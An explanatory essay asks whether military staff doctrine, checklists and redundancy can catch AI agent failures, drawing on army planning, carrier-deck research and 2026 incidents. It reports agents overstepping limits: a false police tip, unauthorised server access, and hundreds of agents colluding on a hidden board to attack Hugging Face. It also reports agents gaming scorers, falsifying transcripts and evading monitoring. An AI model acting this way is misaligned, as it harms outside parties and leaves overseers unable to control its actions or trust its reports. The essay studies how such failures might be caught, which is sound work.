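# Can military doctrine, checklists and staff redundancy make up for the failures seen in civilian AI agents?

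## What are the military safeguards, and where do AI agents fit in?

A military staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, make plans and write orders for a commander. Staffs often work with too little sleep, time and information, and armed forces have developed safeguards to catch staff mistakes before they affect the troops. These include written procedures, checklists, drills, reviews of one group's work by another, and rules on who may approve what.

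An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and a goal, which carries out several steps without a person directing each one. Agents at civilian firms have acted outside their instructions and reported false results, sometimes without anyone noticing for weeks. The US armed forces now have agents too, many of them for office work, and are bringing them into planning and targeting. Some officers and analysts expect the habits of a well-run headquarters to catch the failures that companies missed. Others think these habits depend on a human staff and become less effective once agents do the routine steps.

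### One order through a brigade headquarters

The US Army plans with the military decision-making process (MDMP), a seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual the Army has since replaced, lists the steps in sequence: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. A course of action is a candidate plan.

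In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades, a few thousand soldiers, to seize a town across a river within two days. The only bridge would break under the brigade's tanks, but an old report in the files overstates the weight it can bear.

When a unit receives its mission, the executive officer, who runs the staff, alerts everyone and draws up a timeline of who must deliver which product to whom. The staff also gathers its tools, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for junior leaders, *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), says include the standard operating procedures (SOPs) of the unit and of the headquarters above it. An SOP is a unit's written, rehearsed way of doing a recurring task. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, explains that planning itself needs an SOP because many battalion planners are young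 and inexperienced, and even the officers who should teach them the MDMP have probably had little practice leading it. With an SOP, a new captain knows that the engineers must deliver a route assessment by a set hour, and the executive officer notices if none arrives. This check does not detect errors in an assessment that arrives on time.

The staff does most of its reading during mission analysis. It works out what the division wants, studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, and separates what it knows from what it is assuming. The Center for Army Lessons Learned breaks this into eighteen smaller steps, which a staff can turn into a checklist, a short list of steps or conditions that someone must confirm before work goes on. The bridge should come up when the staff identifies its critical facts and assumptions, if someone asks when an engineer last looked at it. Meanwhile, the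 commander does a separate analysis, partly to be able to judge the staff's work quickly. This adds redundancy, which means that more than one person or system can catch the same error.

Next the staff develops several courses of action and war-games each one, with one officer playing the enemy while the others talk through their moves. Having to explain aloud how the tanks will cross a river gives an engineer a fair chance of questioning an assumption about the bridge. The staff then compares the options against criteria it set earlier. Cross-checking cells, which are groups in the headquarters that review other groups' work, can do much of their work during these middle steps. For example, lawyers might review the buildings that the artillery plans to hit, and civilian-harm specialists might ask who lives in them.

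One named officer, the brigade commander, has formal authority over the course of action. Formal authority is the assigned right to approve or stop an action, with personal answerability for the result. The staff writes the order and sends it to the battalions.

Errors can still surface after that. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel, recalls the end of a rehearsal at Hohenfels, a training area in Germany. An airborne infantry battalion was preparing to attack a town at night, with four companies on the same route. When the battalion commander asked for final questions, a company commander asked for the order of march. Nobody had settled it, so the senior officers had to devise a scheme on the spot.

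A drill is a response that a team practises until it needs little deliberation. Unlike a rehearsal, which practises one plan, a drill applies whatever the plan. Examples are what a crew does when the vehicle in front hits a mine, and what an operations centre does on hearing that its own artillery is landing on friendly troops. Drills help mainly during execution, so they would limit the damage after the first tank had gone through the bridge but would not stop that tank from driving onto it.

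*The Digital Battle Staff* (Marshall, 2026) gives two estimates of how long a brigade's full planning cycle takes, 16 to 26 hours in one passage and 48 to 72 in another. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warned in 2015 that rushed units often skipped steps, that this often hurt the mission, and that early errors caused more and more trouble as planning went on.

### Agents, chatbots and Maven

A chatbot answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer, while an agent carries out the next steps itself. If an officer in the invented brigade asks a chatbot to summarise the division's order, the officer reads the summary and then looks for the bridge report. An agent assigned the whole mission analysis would open the order, search the files, find the bridge report, calculate march times from it and draft the slides. The officer would see the slides rather than the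 report itself, whose date might have made a human reader suspicious.

The term "AI agent" covers a wide range of software. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives modest examples, such as running a scheduled search or an email campaign. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) imagine planning, intelligence and logistics agents that revise a war plan together overnight and have recommendations ready for humans in the morning. Tadross and Strohmeyer work for Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and the article discloses their commercial interest.

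Marshall describes Blue, a product of the startup Exia Labs, which assigns parts of the military decision-making process (MDMP) to separate agents. One agent sorts incoming orders into fields such as enemy intent and terrain, another analyses the mission and the ground, and another generates courses of action. Units of the 101st Airborne Division and the Washington Army National Guard were testing it by early 2026.

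Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is mainly data-fusion software that puts many streams of information on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US command for the Middle East fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in drone or satellite video and mark them with a yellow box. A user picks a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same screen. Because a person moves the work from each stage to the next, Maven is not an agent, or at least did not begin as one.

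Maven and AI agents are becoming less separate. Palantir has added language models to Maven, and company documents that CSIS reviewed describe a Maven Agent Studio, which supplies assistants with an organisation's own information and tools. A headquarters that has Maven may therefore also have agents, and it matters which of the two produced a given line on the screen.

### Current use in the armed forces

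Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Iran campaign took place between those dates. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

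Most personnel will have encountered agents in more routine work, on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. It opened in December 2025 for back-office tasks. In March 2026 Google introduced a feature for building custom agents on the platform for unclassified work (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that personnel had made 100,000 agents by April. In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) put the number at "hundreds of thousands".

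Officials have given conflicting counts of GenAI.mil's users. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. One week's users cannot outnumber all users to date, so the officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong. Neither figure measures how many people let an agent do work that a colleague used to check. Mazol also said that the department would extend the most capable commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks, where operational planning takes place.

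Agent Network is closer to the battlefield. The Pentagon announced it in June 2026 with its regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders keep every decision. The programme was still at an early stage when it was announced. According to CDAO's *Organization* page, the office plans a framework first and initial targeting agents within the first year.

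The division of labour across the seven steps is fairly clear. A named officer still gives approval, while software takes over gathering, sorting and discarding information, and some of the drafting of options.

The closest comparison abroad is NATO. CSIS notes that some member countries also use Maven, but gives no numbers. Allied headquarters have the same numbered staff sections as American ones, with intelligence in one and operations in another, so their officers face much the same problem when using similar software.

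### Two positions

The fullest case for military doctrine comes from Marshall, a retired lieutenant colonel of airborne infantry. Marshall begins with Louis-Alexandre Berthier, who divided the headquarters of the French Army of Italy into four departments in 1795. Napoleon used that staff to direct an army too large for one person to control, the Prussians formalised it, and NATO's numbered staff sections descend from it. Marshall says AI companies have now arrived at the same design without reading any military doctrine. Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and the coding firm Cursor all build systems in which a lead agent splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to specialised workers. Marshall argues that anyone with more agents than one person can direct has to build a staff.

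Marshall argues that the companies have the structure but lack the discipline that makes it work, and he cites two studies from 2025. The first, by researchers at Google and MIT, ran 180 controlled experiments and found that teams of agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks with a fixed sequence. Errors grew 17.2 times faster in teams without central control than in a single agent, and 4.4 times faster in teams with it. The second, from Berkeley, examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. By Marshall's count, 68% of the failures arose before execution began or after it ended, because the job was poorly defined or the result went unchecked. An army staff spends up to 40% of its planning time on mission analysis to prevent such failures. Marshall advises companies to hire military planners and quality-assurance specialists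 and to treat agents as an operations problem.

When US Special Operations Command asked industry for AI agents, it ruled out "online learning" in lethal operations, because a model that changes during a mission is no longer the model that the command certified.

The experiments partly support Marshall's argument. Central control, the arrangement he considers closest to military command, removed about three quarters of the error growth, but errors still grew more than four times as fast as in a lone agent. A similar organisation chart is weak evidence that agents have the same checks as a military staff, because the officers in Berthier's departments read what they passed on and had to answer for it. The failure rates are also old, and agents have improved a great deal since they were measured. Marshall accepts that the same failures occur in military systems, and he regards doctrine as the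 cure.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties. It judged that AI decision aids could make both faster with fewer people while preserving quality and human judgement, though with new risks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, likewise presents Agent Network as offering both speed and accountability.

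Several sources give reasons to doubt that existing military procedures can simply carry over to AI agents. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, questions how quickly militaries are trading deliberation for speed. Jensen and colleagues favour agents but also think they will require new doctrine and staff processes. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends replacing present staffs with smaller ones.

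These worries share the argument that much of the checking in a headquarters is a by-product of people doing their work. For example, a lieutenant reading a bridge report to make a slide notices how old the report is, even though nobody assigned the lieutenant to check it. When an agent makes the slide, the SOP is still in force and somebody still ticks the box, but the lieutenant no longer reads the report to make it.

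Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, told Defense One that the danger lies in a confident agent with no limits, no log and no human responsible for the decision. Either side could cite him, because armies have all three safeguards on paper, but it is disputed whether those safeguards work on an AI agent.

### Four conditions for a check that works

Both camps may be right about different checks. Four conditions cover most of what a check needs to stop an error, though they are only a working test and have no standing in doctrine. The error must be visible to the checker, the checker must be independent of the error's source, the checker must actually look, and there must be time and authority to stop the action. If any one of these fails, the error gets past that check.

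The question at Hohenfels met all four conditions. Anyone who pictured four companies moving along one road could see the gap in the plan. The company commander who asked had not written the plan, and he had good reason to check it because his own soldiers would be on that road. The battalion's senior officers, who had the authority to change the plan, were in the room hours before the attack.

Agents make each condition harder to meet in a different way. The checker loses visibility when given a finished product without the material behind it. A commander can reject a bad option on the screen but cannot tell that an agent discarded a good one or treated an old report as current.

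The independence of a second check is easy to overrate. The commander's separate analysis provides a second opinion on the bridge only if the commander does not take the weight limit from the same file. The same applies to software. GenAI.mil now offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". Three models from three companies probably share fewer faults than three runs of one model, but if all three use the old bridge report, they may well agree on the wrong weight limit.

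It is hard to tell from outside whether anyone checked before approving, because careful and careless approvals leave the same signature. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels that Maven's models produce, and CSIS maintains that the software can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. The most striking result it cites comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq invasion. This is a large gain in output per person, but it does not measure how many errors were caught, and the smaller cell has far fewer people to catch them.

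A lawyer or commander with the authority to reject a target also needs enough time to find a reason to do so. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, as Harper reported, or about 340 a day. That average does not show how long anyone spent on a single strike, because planners may have vetted many of the targets long before the war and many officers would have shared the reviewing.

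## What went wrong with civilian agents, and who should have noticed?

Records of several failures at AI companies in 2026 are detailed enough to show which of the four conditions failed. The failures happened in tests rather than in customers' offices, and the companies themselves supplied most of the facts, so the records are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often agents fail.

### Incidents at the AI companies

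Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

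Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had known nothing about it. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The department did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same filter would stop another one.

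The evidence was in a transcript (the record of what an agent read, wrote and did), but nobody looked at it for those ten weeks. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July but started with cybersecurity tests, where it expected the most severe incidents, and widened the search only later. That order was sensible, but it left an ordinary web-browsing exercise until near the end.

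Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server or reached data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task. The company judges the real-world harm minimal, which fits the cases it describes. But as Rijo points out, it gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. Anthropic has cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools catch such behaviour reliably.

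In another incident, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during four cybersecurity tests, and one of the breaches went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January. Anthropic identified that set in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four cases and nothing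 else as serious.

The January model was working from a false assumption that people had put into its instructions, much as the invented brigade was working from an old bridge report. A checklist suits this problem because someone can test a network connection in a minute or two before a run. The security experts interviewed in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) also thought that better operational controls were the main lesson. The later search failed for a different reason. The agents never opened one set of transcripts, so they could not have found anything in it, however well they read.

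The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately left internet access on in its own hacking test of another model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. That rate, about one run in five, is high, and it is one of the few available. But the model was doing offensive security work with its usual cyber safeguards off, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent drafting a logistics annex would act outside its task.

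OpenAI's incident was much larger. In July 2026 its agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The trouble usually began with agents that had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that some recognised the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway.

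The first signs had appeared two months earlier. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a conference talk by OpenAI. Agents began leaving notes for one another in May. On July 4 their activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI then revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw. Within days it had launched tens of thousands of agents in a new test, and the messages started again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the run continue.

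Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI was also investigating. By Willison's account, it learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the test so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. It concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its production systems would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

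People at OpenAI had seen part of the problem, and had the authority to stop the work, weeks before the agents attacked another company. They seem to have treated the July outage as a technical fault to repair. On an army firing range, anyone who sees something unsafe can call a cease-fire, and firing stops until someone has found out why. A similar rule might have helped, but only if someone had seen the agents leaving each other notes as unsafe rather than just odd.

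The agents were also rather well organised. METR describes one that sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and others that delegated parts of theirs. They developed conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage the work. This complicates Marshall's case for military discipline among agents, because these agents had improvised something like a staff and used it to cheat more effectively.

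METR's investigators had trouble checking the agents' work even with OpenAI's cooperation. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified passages on a small scale. There was so much material that the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that the removals it did not flag were unimportant to its conclusions.

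### Failures in ordinary business use

Companies that merely use agents publish much less about what goes wrong. In the best-known case, in July 2025, a coding agent deleted a firm's live database during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented failures in working deployments. In some of these, agents ran in endless loops, retried a step without limit, or used up their budget of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge.

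Failures of this sort tend to get noticed because somebody has to pay the bill. A plausible report with a wrong number in it costs no more than a correct one, so it may never appear in a catalogue of failures. The same paper cites an industry list that includes partial completion and "hallucinated completion", in which an agent reports finishing work it has not done, but the paper gives no frequency for either.

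Experiments suggest that quiet failures are common. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, found that runs with wrong results often finished without an error signal. A planning timeline, which flags only late products, would not catch these failures.

### Why teams of agents fail

Marshall quotes failure rates from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a Berkeley study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that remains the standard attempt to explain failures in teams of agents. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), its first version covered 150 tasks in five frameworks, which are software kits for building such teams. Expert annotators read the records of the runs, called traces, and identified fourteen types of failure. The researchers later expanded the collection to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and used a language model to label them.

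The fourteen failure modes fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives their shares as about 42% for poor specification of the task or the team, 37% for agents working at cross purposes, and 21% for inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a possible place for a check: the task and role descriptions, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the job finished. Army planning has a counterpart for each: mission analysis for the descriptions, reviews by other staff sections for the handoffs, and the commander's approval for the completion criteria. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also warns that checking every component separately cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that each work as designed can still cause an accident together.

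Marshall's figure of 68% for failures that began before or after execution is too high. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the Berkeley categories to agents that carry out investigations, puts failures from agents working at cross purposes at 32.3%. That leaves 68% for the other two groups, which is presumably where Marshall got the number. But the specification group includes agents that repeat completed steps (15.7%) and agents that ignore explicit instructions (11.8%), and both failures happen during the work. Without them, the 68% falls to about 40%. Better mission analysis could still help with many failures, but it would not stop an agent from disregarding a well-written task. The paper's numbers also closely match Berkeley's, which suggests that it may be repeating them, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

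Its definitions are still useful. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8% of failures, and agents withholding information from one another for less than 1%. Incorrect verification, where a check takes place but passes a faulty result, accounts for 9.1%. A headquarters that records only whether a review happened would count these cases as successes.

All these percentages are less reliable than they look. *MAESTRO* gave the same results to several language models acting as judges and found that they disagreed about the detailed causes of failure, and that different models failed in different ways. The Berkeley team used a language model to label most of its traces, so its failure categories will probably hold up better than the percentages assigned to them.

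*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a closer view of how errors pass from one agent to another. In it, teams of agents estimated probabilities for prediction-market questions. In one case the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones accepted thin evidence from the earlier ones and made a confident forecast. In another, agents criticised each other's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Still, the second should worry anyone who plans to replace a war game with a discussion among agents, because a war game is useful largely because one officer can hold out against the others.

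In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, the Berkeley researchers argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when the structure is flawed. Marshall would welcome that conclusion, but the researchers also tried the obvious organisational repairs, clearer roles and better coordination, and found them insufficient. The results support treating agent failures as a problem of organisation, but they do not show that an existing form of organisation, military or otherwise, solves it.

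One reason may be that agents are unlike the people for whom the organisation was designed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but can do so more often because the members think differently. It also advises retesting any agent after a software update. Armies are used to turnover, but a model update can amount to replacing all of a brigade's captains overnight, which does not normally happen.

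### Which safeguard should catch which failure

The Berkeley categories sort failures by cause. A headquarters deciding where to put its reviewers also needs to know what those failures look like when they occur.

| What arrives | Civilian example | Military safeguard that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible output | An invented sighting in a murder case | A cross-checking cell with its own source of information |
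| Action outside the assignment | Agents in a test attack a real company | Limits in the order, and an officer who must approve exceptions |
| False report of completion | Agents falsify parts of their transcripts | Inspection of the work itself |
| Errors shared among agents | Later agents build on earlier agents' thin evidence | Redundancy, such as a commander's analysis based on other sources |

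The cross-checking cell is most likely to succeed where it already works from separate records. A lawyer who looks up a building in a different database can find that it is a clinic, even if an agent's target description is well written.

Limits in an order are harder to apply to agents than they first appear. The Philadelphia instructions listed forbidden actions but omitted the harmful one, sending the police a false murder tip. Military orders try to cover such gaps by stating the mission's purpose, so that a subordinate can judge cases nobody foresaw. Almost any officer would see that sending the tip was wrong, whatever the list said. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had judged their assignment correctly and went ahead anyway, so a written limit is weak protection unless something also blocks the action. An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's *The Hugging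 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in explaining the incident. A company commander who cannot take a hill within the order's limits can report that and ask for new instructions, and a task description can allow an agent to do the same.

For false reports, the closest military practice is the inspection before a patrol, when a sergeant opens the rucksack instead of asking whether the soldier has packed it. Reading an agent's log is closer to asking. Besides the falsified transcripts at OpenAI, there are test scenarios, described by Anthropic, in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic's scenarios were experiments, so they show that agents can do this but not how often they do it at work. To check an agent's report, an inspector has to open the file, count the trucks or rerun the calculation,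 which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

### Civilian firms with strict procedures

Civilian organizations use these safeguards too. At many software firms, a second engineer reads each change before it goes live (code review). The firm may then release the change to a small share of users and watch for problems, and changes to important systems often need a named person's approval. Airline crews work through checklists, and the two pilots monitor each other. Reactor operators in the United States hold individual licences from a federal regulator and work under written limits that state when they must shut the reactor down. A brigade's planning SOP is less strict than these reactor rules because the unit writes it and can change it.

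The engineers who ran the OpenAI test could have drawn on strict practices from their own industry. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was mostly an ordinary operational failure. Over 30 years, security teams have learned to assume that an isolated environment will eventually fail, and to add monitoring and barriers that limit the damage when it does. In Horatau's view, OpenAI did not build its test environment on that assumption. The argument explains the breach better than it explains why hundreds of agents cooperated in it, but it shows that the missing safeguard was already familiar to civilian engineers.

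OpenAI had suitable guardrails on its production systems. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests before its web-browsing exercises. Both companies' checks were weakest where staff did not expect an agent to harm outsiders, which had little to do with being civilian. The armed forces could easily repeat this pattern, because their strictest reviews cover strikes, not the agents that personnel build for themselves on GenAI.mil. A supply clerk's home-made agent probably gets far less scrutiny than a target does, even if a planner later relies on its figures.

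Civilian aviation also has routine outside investigations, which AI companies and armed forces mostly lack. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst cases. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Armed forces usually investigate their own accidents, and secrecy can keep the findings from other units that use the same software.

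Some civilian safeguards work only because a firm has time to wait or can undo a mistake. Anthropic could switch off internet access for every internal evaluation while it tested new monitoring tools, and a software firm can withdraw a faulty release after an hour. A brigade with two days to seize a town cannot test a bridge crossing with one per cent of its tanks and spend a week studying the results.

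## How well did these safeguards work when people did all the work?

Armed forces carry out many operations that they cannot pause or undo, and some of these have excellent safety records. The best-known research on how people achieve this comes from aircraft carriers. In two failures elsewhere, one over Iraq in 1994 and one at an air base in North Dakota in 2007, an error got past nearly all of a series of checks. People did all the work in all three settings, so these cases provide a baseline for judging what changes when agents take over some of it.

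### Carrier flight decks

In 1984 three academics from the University of California, Berkeley, began studying high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with far fewer accidents than their complexity would suggest. One of the three, Todd La Porte, had been a Marine Corps pilot, and Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* credits him with getting the team aboard two aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported what they saw there in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987).

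The carriers seemed unlikely candidates because their crews were young and largely inexperienced. Almost the whole crew changed about every forty months, and half the officers left each year. The researchers also studied an electricity grid and air traffic control, which depend instead on long training and stable teams.

The arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing jet, is the clearest example of how the crew coped. Before each landing, sailors set four braking engines for that aircraft's weight and speed. A setting for too heavy an aircraft can make the cable tear out the jet's tailhook, and a setting for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck into the sea. A different team sets each engine by hand in a separate compartment. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen on the same communications net, and two other stations repeat the settings aloud.

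In April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* took its 250,000th landing. Those landings involved about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced sailors thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years, and the researchers used that figure to estimate a rate of about one in a million. The ships did not record errors that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many the listeners caught.

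The arrangement also dealt with common-cause failure, in which one underlying fault defeats several checks at once. Four teams in four compartments were unlikely to make the same mistake independently. They could all be wrong together only if the control tower gave them the wrong weight, and the Navy had added more independent checks there.

Listening to the radio traffic worked because the listeners knew the routine and often each other's jobs. The traffic at first sounded like meaningless chatter to the researchers. Experienced sailors reacted almost at once to anything that departed from the routine they expected, though they did not follow the traffic word by word either. Most officers and many senior sailors knew several jobs besides their own, so they could tell when a neighbour's work sounded wrong.

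Rochlin and colleagues, who had expected a ship run by orders and salutes, found that the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone. Superiors might later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they did not punish a false alarm and often praised a correct one in public. Officers planned the next day's flights largely by arguing with one another, and appealed to a superior only when they could not agree. Rank still helped, because officers whose standing was secure had little reason to hoard information.

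Training was continuous, and all but the most junior people aboard taught others while still learning themselves. Newcomers kept questioning routines that more experienced crew members defended. The researchers thought this training and questioning protected the crew from complacency. They gave less credit to written procedures. Manuals and SOPs recorded past mistakes and set limits, but did not explain how to run the whole ship well. One senior chief said, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it."

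These safeguards depend on time at sea, experienced petty officers and people with capacity to spare. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly rose. The researchers also warned that the Navy was reluctant to admit when a ship was not ready, and that commanders would have to accept more risk in wartime.

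The study describes well how a carrier works but gives weaker evidence for why it is safe. The team chose organizations with good records, did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, and called its own conclusions preliminary. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book from the same field, points out that the original research covered parts of organizations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the rest of the ship. According to Flight Safety Australia, the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but angled decks and better landing aids must account for some of that drop, so the figures don't show how much the safeguards helped.

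A planning staff also gets much less practice than a carrier crew. During heavy flying, the crew may set the engines up to a thousand times a day, and it learns within seconds of each landing whether the setting was right. The brigade in the invented example might plan a river crossing once or twice a year, and a wrong assumption about a bridge could remain in the plan for days. Carrier research therefore supports overlapping checks among people who do the work constantly, but it gives much weaker support for a checklist that a staff rarely uses.

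### Normal accidents and nuclear near-misses

The Berkeley team was answering a more pessimistic theory. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or even see at the time, and tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small faults then combine into an accident that no single mistake explains.

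Perrow's argument implies that adding checks can add risk, because a new safety device is also a new part that can interact with the others. He also thought that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and fixed responses, and he doubted that one organization could provide both. The carrier researchers thought they had watched crews do so, by switching from strict hierarchy to a much looser structure when flying began.

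Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested the two theories on the US nuclear forces. The optimists believed that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties" (Sagan's summary, quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). The nuclear forces were a favorable case for this view, since few organizations have had more money, discipline or backup systems. Sagan found a series of close calls that the public had not heard about in formerly classified archives.

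One false alarm came on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending. Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. A training tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real attack. The error became clear when nothing exploded.

Another safeguard nearly caused the error it was meant to prevent. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying near Thule, Greenland, the site of a radar that would warn of a Soviet attack. If headquarters lost contact with Thule, the bomber's crew could report whether the base was still there. In January 1968 a fire broke out aboard and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. None of its bombs produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, or if the bomber had hit the radar, headquarters would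 have lost the radar and its backup together, roughly what it expected to see in an attack. Sagan returned to the hazards of redundancy in a 2004 paper.

Sagan also found that the nuclear forces learned poorly from such events. Officers whose careers depended on a clean record had reason to hide close calls or describe them as proof that the safeguards worked. Such incentives make it harder than it sounds to copy the carrier crews' habit of praising people who raise an alarm.

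In *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. It had asked how some organizations did so much better than expected, and what burdens the effort placed on them. That is a fair account of the 1987 study, but the dispute is still hard to settle. The nuclear forces never started an accidental war, which supports the optimists, but they came close more than once, which supports Perrow. Optimists can also conclude that any organization that fails was not a high-reliability organization after all, while pessimists can say that a successful one has yet to have its accident.

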